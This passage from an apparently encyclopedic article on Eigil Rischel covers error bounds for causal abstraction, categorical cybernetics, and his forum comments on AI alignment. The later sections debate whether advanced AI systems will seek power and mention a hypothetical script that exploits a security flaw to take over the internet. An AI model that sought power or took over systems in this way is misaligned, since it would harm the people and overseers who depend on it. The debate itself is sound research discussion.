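So the second term is at most $d(I', f^m I f^i)$, which is at most $\mathrm{error}(f)$. This holds for every choice of variables, and hence

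$$\mathrm{error}(g \circ f) \le \mathrm{error}(f) + \mathrm{error}(g).$$

Rischel and Weichwald phrase this in terms of *enriched categories*, in which the collection of morphisms from one object to another has extra structure that composition must respect. FinStoch becomes enriched with a distance between any two kernels that have the same inputs and outputs. Composing both kernels with a third never increases this distance. FinMod is enriched differently, since each morphism has an error, and the error of a composite is at most the sum of the errors of the morphisms composed.

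The derivation uses only the triangle inequality and the rule about further processing, so other distances with both properties would work too. Some natural distances don't satisfy the rule about further processing. If the distance depends on how far apart the outcomes are, relabelling two outcomes so that they lie twice as far apart doubles the error. Rischel and Weichwald note that one can still use such a distance by allowing only maps that never move outcomes further apart.

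### Simplifying the heated room twice

The room with two heaters can serve as $M$. $M'$ merges the heaters into one variable, "heating", which is on if at least one heater is. Heating is on with probability 0.40, and when it is on, the room is warm with probability $(0.35 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times 0.9)/0.40 = 0.55$. $M''$ is $M'$ without the arrow from heating to warmth, so the room is warm with probability 0.25 whether or not the heating is on.

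The intervention kernel must also specify what "turn the heating on" means in $M$. Suppose the caretaker always switches on both heaters. Then $M$ gives a warm room with probability 0.90, $M'$ with 0.55 and $M''$ with 0.25. For the first step, the average of 0.90 and 0.55 is 0.725, and the three entropies give $0.849 - \tfrac12(0.469 + 0.993) = 0.118$. The distance is the square root of this, 0.343. No other intervention gives a larger distance for either step or for the two together, so these distances are the errors.

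| | Jensen–Shannon distance | Jensen–Shannon divergence | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M$ to $M'$ | 0.343 | 0.118 | 0.293 |
| $M'$ to $M''$ | 0.263 | 0.069 | 0.204 |
| Sum of the steps | 0.606 | 0.187 | 0.497 |
| $M$ to $M''$, measured directly | 0.586 | 0.344 | 0.951 |

The actual error, 0.586, is just under the bound of 0.606. In the other two columns, the total error is nearly twice the sum of the step errors, so the bound needs the square root. For the air conditioners, Rischel and Weichwald report errors of 0.2 and 0.22 for the two steps and 0.37 overall.

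The first error comes entirely from the caretaker's habit. If the caretaker switched on one heater or both in the proportions in which they normally occur, $M$ would also give 0.55, and merging the heaters would introduce no error.

### Error relative to the real world

So far the error compares one model with another. To connect it to reality, Rischel and Weichwald describe a guessing game. One player picks an intervention, and a coin flip determines whether it is carried out for real or simulated with the model. The other player sees the result and states a probability that it was real. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, the best possible average score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the world and the model, so experiments could in principle estimate this divergence.

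If $e(M)$ is that score for $M$, and $f : M \to M'$ has error $\varepsilon$, then $\sqrt{e(M')} \le \sqrt{e(M)} + \varepsilon$. For example, if $M$ scores 0.01 and the error is 0.2, we know without a new experiment that $M'$ scores at most 0.09. This assumes that people carry out interventions in $M'$ exactly as the intervention kernel specifies, and the paper states this assumption only informally.

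### Lost information and chains of variables

Rischel's master's thesis already contained a similar error measure. It starts from interventions on the detailed model, so it needs no intervention kernel. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues, 2023) used this measure to learn abstractions, taking the largest error over all interventions as the overall error. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) still uses the thesis's definition of abstraction, pairs it with an error measure, and calls an abstraction consistent if its error is zero.

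A low error doesn't make a model useful. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) considers a laboratory that wants to simplify its model of smoking and lung cancer. One candidate has an error of about 0.385 by the thesis's measure. Another has a single variable with a single possible value, and its error is 0 because it makes no predictions that could be wrong. The 2021 error can also be low for a useless model.

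They therefore made the thesis's measure one of a family of four. One of the others translates the simple model's predictions back into the detailed variables, which exposes lost information. All four keep the Jensen–Shannon distance and obey Rischel's bound for successive abstractions. When a measure has to translate a high-level value into low-level ones, it spreads probability evenly over the matching values. In the heated room, the first heater alone, the second alone and both together would each have probability one third, and the room would be warm with probability 0.63 instead of 0.90. They acknowledge that an even spread may be physically meaningless, and point to Rischel and Weichwald's intervention kernel as an alternative.

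Zennaro and colleagues also show that a different kind of compositionality, along a chain of variables inside one model, fails. Suppose the simple model has arrows from X to Y and from Y to Z, and it predicts perfectly how X affects Y and how Y affects Z. The simple model can still be wrong about how X affects Z if the detailed model also has a direct arrow from X to Z.

For instance, let X be a fair coin, let Y copy X, and let Z be 1 if X and Y differ and 0 if they match. If someone sets Y, X is still a fair coin, so Z is 1 half the time. In the simple model, Z is therefore a coin flip whatever Y is. But if someone sets X, Y copies it and Z is always 0. The simple model still predicts a coin flip, and the distance between the two predictions is 0.56.

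This doesn't contradict the 2021 theorem, which concerns a chain of models. Rischel and Weichwald's error would reveal the mistake, since it is the maximum over every set of variables to intervene on. But a model with ten variables has 1,024 such sets, each with many possible values. Checking a simplification one arrow at a time can miss mistakes, and Zennaro and colleagues name this lack of compositionality as the main obstacle to a faster check.

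### Abstraction as a natural transformation

Lorenz and Tull return to exact abstraction and generalise it. They treat a model as an assignment of an actual process, such as a Markov kernel, to each *query*, such as "the distribution of the outputs when someone sets this variable". An abstraction matches high-level queries $Q_H$ with low-level queries $Q_L$ and supplies translation maps $\tau$ from low-level values to high-level ones, such that

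$$\tau \circ Q_L = Q_H \circ \tau.$$

Answering the detailed query and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then answering the simple query. Category theorists call a family of maps a *natural transformation* if it satisfies all such equations. The equation covers exact transformations and several later definitions, and also makes sense for quantum circuits.

Lorenz and Tull prove that two successive abstractions compose into another, which meets half of Rischel and Weichwald's demand. The other half, a bound on the error, does not arise because Lorenz and Tull's equations hold exactly. They cite the 2021 paper as related work on how such bounds behave, and leave approximate abstraction to future research. Combining their general queries with an error that adds up across successive abstractions therefore remains an open problem.

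### Neural networks

Rischel and Weichwald don't apply their error measure to neural networks, and Zennaro and colleagues tested their measures on small simulated models of smoking and health. Neural networks are a main motivation for Lorenz and Tull. The detailed model can be a network, in which every number is known, and the simple model can be a causal model that people can read. An abstraction between the two would explain the network's behaviour. Lorenz and Tull develop the theory for this but don't run experiments on trained networks. They say that approximate abstractions are important for machine learning in practice.

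*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compares more than thirty ways of judging a simplified explanation on ten systems, including a gas, a predator–prey simulation and a microprocessor. The paper's own measure, the Causal Abstraction Error, was the only one to pass every test. Like the earlier error measures, it compares predictions under interventions, but it averages over randomly sampled interventions instead of taking the worst case. This makes it practical for large systems, but a rare, serious mistake barely raises the score.

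Explanations of neural networks usually leave out most of the network as irrelevant. The measure of Méloux and colleagues also tests whether the omitted parts are irrelevant, by disturbing them and seeing whether the result changes. In two of six controlled experiments, versions of the measure without this check missed the fault. The question of whether omitted parts matter doesn't arise in the same form for Rischel and Weichwald, because their definition assigns every detailed variable to some simple one.

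Méloux and colleagues say that the 2023 measures fail to preserve the compositionality of valid abstractions. Their claim fits a chain of variables, but it can't be right for a chain of models, because Zennaro and colleagues proved a bound that makes the total error zero when both steps have zero error.

One of the ten systems is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, that ranks the items in a list by size. Méloux and colleagues tested a wrong explanation of it, which differs from the right one only when the first item is the smallest. The number of interventions they needed to detect the error grew in proportion to the length of the list, because the first item is less likely to be the smallest in a longer list. Network size had no further effect. The right explanation was known in advance because a compiler had produced this transformer directly from a short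 program. With a trained network, researchers would have to find the right explanation first.

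## Models of agents and the public record on AI alignment

In 2021 Rischel also worked on models of systems that use feedback to pursue a goal, such as a neural network in training or a player in a game. *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (2021), which Rischel wrote with Matteo Capucci, Bruno Gavranović and Jules Hedges, describes both in the same terms. All four were then at Strathclyde. The paper is pure theory and doesn't discuss AI alignment. Rischel's few public remarks on AI are in forum comments.

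### Optics

An *optic* is a process with a forward pass and a backward pass. The forward pass takes an input to an output, and the backward pass takes feedback on the output to feedback on the input. If inputs come from $X$ and outputs from $Y$, with feedback of types $X'$ and $Y'$, the two passes are morphisms

$$v : X \to M \otimes Y, \qquad u : M \otimes Y' \to X'.$$

The object $M$, called the *residual*, holds whatever the forward pass saves for the backward pass to use.

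For example, suppose the forward pass squares a number. It takes 3 to 9 and saves the 3. The feedback is the rate at which some final error grows as the output increases, say 2. The square of $x$ grows $2x$ times as fast as $x$, so the backward pass multiplies the feedback by $2 \times 3$ and returns 12. The forward pass could instead save 6, and the backward pass would then only have to multiply the feedback by 6. Both versions give the same results, and the definition counts them as the same optic.

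Optics chain together. The forward passes run in order, and then the backward passes run in reverse order.

A *parametrised optic* has an extra input, the parameter, which a controller chooses. It also has an extra output on the backward pass, which tells the controller how the choice turned out. In the simplest case the two passes are

$$v : P \otimes X \to M \otimes Y, \qquad u : M \otimes Y' \to Q \otimes X',$$

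where $P$ contains the parameters and $Q$ the feedback on them. In a chain of parametrised optics, each link keeps its own parameter.

"Fibre optics", another 2021 paper that Rischel co-wrote, looks for a common generalisation of optics and dependent lenses. He later took up this problem for Markov categories in his thesis.

### Training a neural network

One example is a network with a single weight $p$, which multiplies its input $x$ by $p$. With a weight of 2 and an input of 3, it predicts 6. If the right answer is 12, the squared error is 36, and its derivative with respect to the prediction is $2 \times (6 - 12) = -12$.

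The backward pass multiplies this $-12$ by the input to get the feedback for the weight, $-36$, and by the weight to get the feedback for the input, $-24$. If an earlier layer produced the 3, that layer receives $-24$ and does the same with its own weight. This is backpropagation, the usual way to calculate how each weight in a network affects the error. Capucci and colleagues derive it from the rule for chaining optics, following earlier work by Cruttwell and others.

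The weight still has to change. Gradient descent is itself an optic, which one attaches to the parameter. Its forward pass hands over the weight unchanged, and its backward pass computes a new weight from the old one and the feedback $\nabla p$:

$$(p, \nabla p) \mapsto p - \alpha \nabla p.$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, the new weight is $2 + 0.36 = 2.36$. The network now predicts 7.08, and the squared error falls to about 24.2.

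Attaching something to the parameter in this way is called *reparametrisation*. It doesn't change the network, so one can train the same network towards different goals. A generative adversarial network has two parts with opposite goals. The generator makes samples, such as images, and the discriminator gives each one a score, which should be low if the sample looks real. The generator uses gradient descent to lower the scores of the generated samples, while the discriminator uses gradient ascent, which has a plus sign in place of the minus, to raise them.

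The discriminator also has to evaluate real samples, so it appears twice in the diagram. A second reparametrisation makes both copies use the same weights. Its forward pass copies each weight, and its backward pass adds the feedback from the two copies. If the copies return 3 and $-1$ for a weight, the shared weight receives 2.

### Two players and their payoffs

In a game, the parameter is a player's strategy and the feedback is a payoff. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the paper's main example. The payoffs below are invented, with Anna's listed first and Ben's second.

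| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Anna cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Anna defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The forward pass takes the two moves to the table, and the backward pass returns a payoff to each player. To model what the players want, the paper uses a *selection function*, which takes a context and returns the moves that an agent would accept in it. A context is a function $k$ that gives the outcome of every possible move. The most familiar selection function is argmax, which accepts a move $x$ if $k(x) \ge k(x')$ for every alternative $x'$. Several moves can tie for best, so the paper technically works with relations between moves and contexts. Other selection functions describe other kinds of agent, such as one that accepts any move that pays at least 2.

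If Ben defects, Anna's context assigns 0 to cooperating and 1 to defecting. If he cooperates, it assigns 3 to cooperating and 5 to defecting. In both cases, argmax selects only defection.

The *Nash product* combines two selection functions $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ into one for the pair of players. It accepts the moves $(x, y)$ in a context $k$ exactly when

$$\varepsilon(x, k_y) \quad\text{and}\quad \delta(y, k_x).$$

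Here $k_y$ is the first player's context when the second player's move is fixed at $y$, and $k_x$ is the second player's context when the first player's move is fixed at $x$. So each player must be satisfied with their move given the other's. With two argmax players, the accepted pairs are the Nash equilibria, in which neither player can gain by changing only their own move. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in the table above.

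When strategies can be random, the Nash product allows only independent ones. It excludes a plan in which Anna and Ben both follow the same coin flip, because the paper assumes that the players can't communicate.

Now suppose one person makes both decisions and wants the largest total payoff. The game stays the same, and only the attachment to the parameters changes. Its forward pass supplies both moves, and its backward pass adds the two payoffs. The totals are 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 if one player defects and 2 if both do, so argmax now selects only mutual cooperation. The paper says this is the solution for the Prisoner's Dilemma in general, but it depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector got 7 instead of 5, defecting would still be each player's best move, but the total would be largest, at 7, when one player defected and the other cooperated.

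Researchers previously built large games from small ones using *open games*, which treated a decision and the agent who makes it as one thing. This made it hard to describe an agent who makes several decisions. The new framework separates agents from decisions, and every game in it determines an open game.

The framework describes learning and games in the same way up to the point where the agent responds to feedback. Gradient descent specifies each step of the network's training but doesn't guarantee where it will end, whereas argmax specifies the final result of the game without specifying how the players find it.

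According to a footnote in the paper, agency is a property of a model, not of the system it describes. Mathematically, a parametrised process is an ordinary process with one of its inputs labelled as a parameter. The same physical system could therefore be modelled with or without an agent.

### AI Safety Camp

Rischel reportedly took part in the 2022 AI Safety Camp, where small teams work on alignment projects, but there seems to be no public confirmation. One team there asked what makes learned systems modular, meaning made up of parts that interact more internally than with one another. According to *Selection Theorems*, the team's series of posts, the project began at the camp under the mentorship of John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, and continued with funding from CEA. The posts from the camp credit Lucius Bushnaq, Avery Griffin and Callum McDougall.

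### What makes a model good?

Rischel has written on LessWrong and on its sister site for alignment research, the Alignment Forum, where he has a handful of comments and no posts. The two sites' listings show no dates for most of his comments.

His most developed contribution is a question he asked on LessWrong, in 2021 or earlier. An agent sees some information $x$ and chooses an action $a$. The result depends on the action and on something hidden. A model gives the probability of each result for each $x$ and $a$. Rischel saw that such a model could be judged by whether its probabilities are correct or by whether the actions it recommends turn out well. Only the second test requires a *utility function*, which scores how good each result is. People can therefore discover an accurate model before they know what they want, and share it with others who want something else.

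Rischel asked whether anyone had combined the two by calling a model good if it leads to effective actions for all or most utility functions. He took the idea from attainable utility, a proposal for measuring the impact of an action by how much it changes what an agent could achieve under many different goals. A model needs more detail when it has to serve more goals. For example, a forecast that gives only the chance of rain is good enough for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but not for a farmer who needs to know how much rain will fall.

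He also noted a problem with models that don't specify actions precisely. The probability of a result given "action 1 or action 2" depends on which action the agent is more likely to take. In his 2021 paper with Weichwald, the intervention kernel supplies this information.

Wentworth replied with a variant of the *good regulator theorem*. In the original theorem, some optimal strategy builds a model of its surroundings and then acts on the model. But a much simpler strategy with no model may be just as good. In Wentworth's variant, the agent first sees some data and can keep only a summary of it. It then learns which game it has to play. If the possible games are varied enough, the summary has to contain a full model of everything relevant to them. Wentworth later published the argument in the post "Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem". Another commenter had a similar result for Markov decision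 processes, a standard model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. In that setting, knowing the best achievable results for every goal is equivalent to knowing how the environment behaves, up to relabelling.

*General agents need world models* (2025) proves that any agent that can handle a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that one can extract this model from the agent's behaviour. Better performance or more complex goals require a more accurate model. These later results support Rischel's suggestion that usefulness for many goals and accuracy go together, but they don't show that an agent with one narrow goal needs a model.

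### Utility functions and power-seeking

Rischel's clearest statement about AI risk concerns an argument that advanced AI systems will seek power. The argument starts from theorems that any coherent agent, meaning one whose choices don't contradict one another, acts as if it were maximising a utility function. Its other premise is that for most natural utility functions, the best plan includes acquiring resources and removing opponents. The conclusion is that coherent agents will probably do these things.

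Rischel objected that the theorems show only that "almost any behavior fits into the model". For example, a robot that never moves maximises a utility function that gives 1 for staying still and 0 for anything else. So most coherent behaviour doesn't necessarily lead to power-seeking just because most utility functions do. He presented part of this argument as a paraphrase of the alignment researcher Rohin Shah.

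The objection removes one reason to expect power-seeking, but it gives no reason to think systems won't seek power. Developers train systems to succeed at tasks, rather than choosing at random among coherent behaviours, and resources help with many tasks.

Another exchange, collected on the Alignment Forum in *All of Eigil Rischel's Comments + Replies*, was about whether something that reliably steers the world towards a result must contain a model of the world. One proposed counterexample was a computer with a script that exploits an unknown security flaw and takes over the internet. Rischel answered that hardly any of the states a computer could start in include a script like that. Such a script becomes likely only if we also include the person who wrote it, and that person does have a model of the world.

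Alex Flint, another contributor, replied that hardly any arrangements of atoms include a person who intends to take over the internet, either. A security exploit is much simpler than a human, so it is more likely to arise by chance. This is a serious problem for Rischel's answer, which treats the programmer as given but the script as a coincidence. Anyone using his test would first have to say which starting points are allowed and why.

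### Probability and Cartesian frames

In another comment, Rischel discussed why someone who knows nothing about a number between 0 and 1 should treat all intervals of equal length as equally likely. He argued that one cannot measure such a number exactly and can only observe more and more of its binary digits. If each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the result is the uniform distribution. He added that there may be no right way to extend this to the whole number line.

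David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, replied that choosing binary digits already assumes the answer, because each digit cuts the remaining interval in half. If the digits instead described the square of the number, the first digit would separate numbers below about 0.71 from those above it, and fair digits would give these two unequal parts the same probability. Dalrymple's point agrees with a fact Rischel used in his 2025 paper, that fair coin flips can generate any distribution on the real line, depending on how one reads them, so the flips alone don't favour the uniform distribution.

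Rischel also discussed *Cartesian frames*, Scott Garrabrant's way of describing an agent and its environment without fixing the boundary between them in advance. A frame is a table with a row for each of the agent's options, a column for each possible environment, and the resulting world in each cell. In this invented example, the only thing that matters is whether the agent gets wet.

| | Drizzle | Downpour | Sun |
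|---|---|---|---|
| Take the red umbrella | Dry | Dry | Dry |
| Take the blue umbrella | Dry | Dry | Dry |
| Take no umbrella | Wet | Wet | Dry |

The *biextensional collapse* merges identical rows and identical columns, which here leaves two rows and two columns. Rischel asked whether it has a universal property, like the ones that single out BorelStoch and the whole numbers. Garrabrant suggested that it does, as a *reflector*, a standard way of sending each object to the nearest one of a simpler kind.

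Rischel saw a problem with the maps between the full table and the small one. A map between frames takes the agent's options forwards and the environments backwards, much as a lens does. In a map from the full table to the small one, it is clear where each umbrella goes, but "rain" must be sent back to either drizzle or downpour, and the choice is arbitrary. A map in the opposite direction requires the same kind of arbitrary choice between umbrellas. He proposed splitting the collapse into two steps, one for the rows and one for the columns, each with a natural map. Garrabrant answered "You might be right, I am not sure", but thought that the definition might require only that a suitable map exists, not that it is unique.

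In one of two other threads about the limits of idealised reasoning, a discussion of betting from March 2021 or earlier, Rischel rejected an argument that used infinitely many bets. Suppose a gambler repeatedly bets everything on a fair coin that triples the stake on heads and loses it on tails. Expected wealth grows by half with every flip, so it increases without limit as the number of flips rises. But after infinitely many flips the gambler is ruined with probability 1, so the expected value of the infinite game is zero. Rischel concluded that the infinite game is a bad model of real betting, which is always finite.

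The other thread was about logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Rischel asked which rules of inference such a method follows. After a reply, he accepted that many reasonable-looking rules are impossible. If a computer program could learn too much about a general statement from finitely many cases, an argument like Gödel's would produce a contradiction.

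### Casual remarks

Some of Rischel's comments on AI are brief reactions, such as one to AI-written proofs of mathematical olympiad problems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. One proof was a single line that called an existing search tool for inequalities and gave it three hints from the AI, each stating that a certain square is not negative. Rischel thought the tool had done most of the proving. He said he would be "much more impressed" by a proof of an olympiad problem in combinatorics or number theory, such as problem 1 or 5 from 2021, though he deferred to people with more experience of proof assistants. AI systems have since proved far harder theorems.

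He also looked briefly at investment funds that specialise in AI and found that most were ordinary technology funds labelled as AI funds. In a comment on careers, he endorsed the advice to seek an unusual combination of skills rather than try to be the best at one, and said he had used it to guide his own research.
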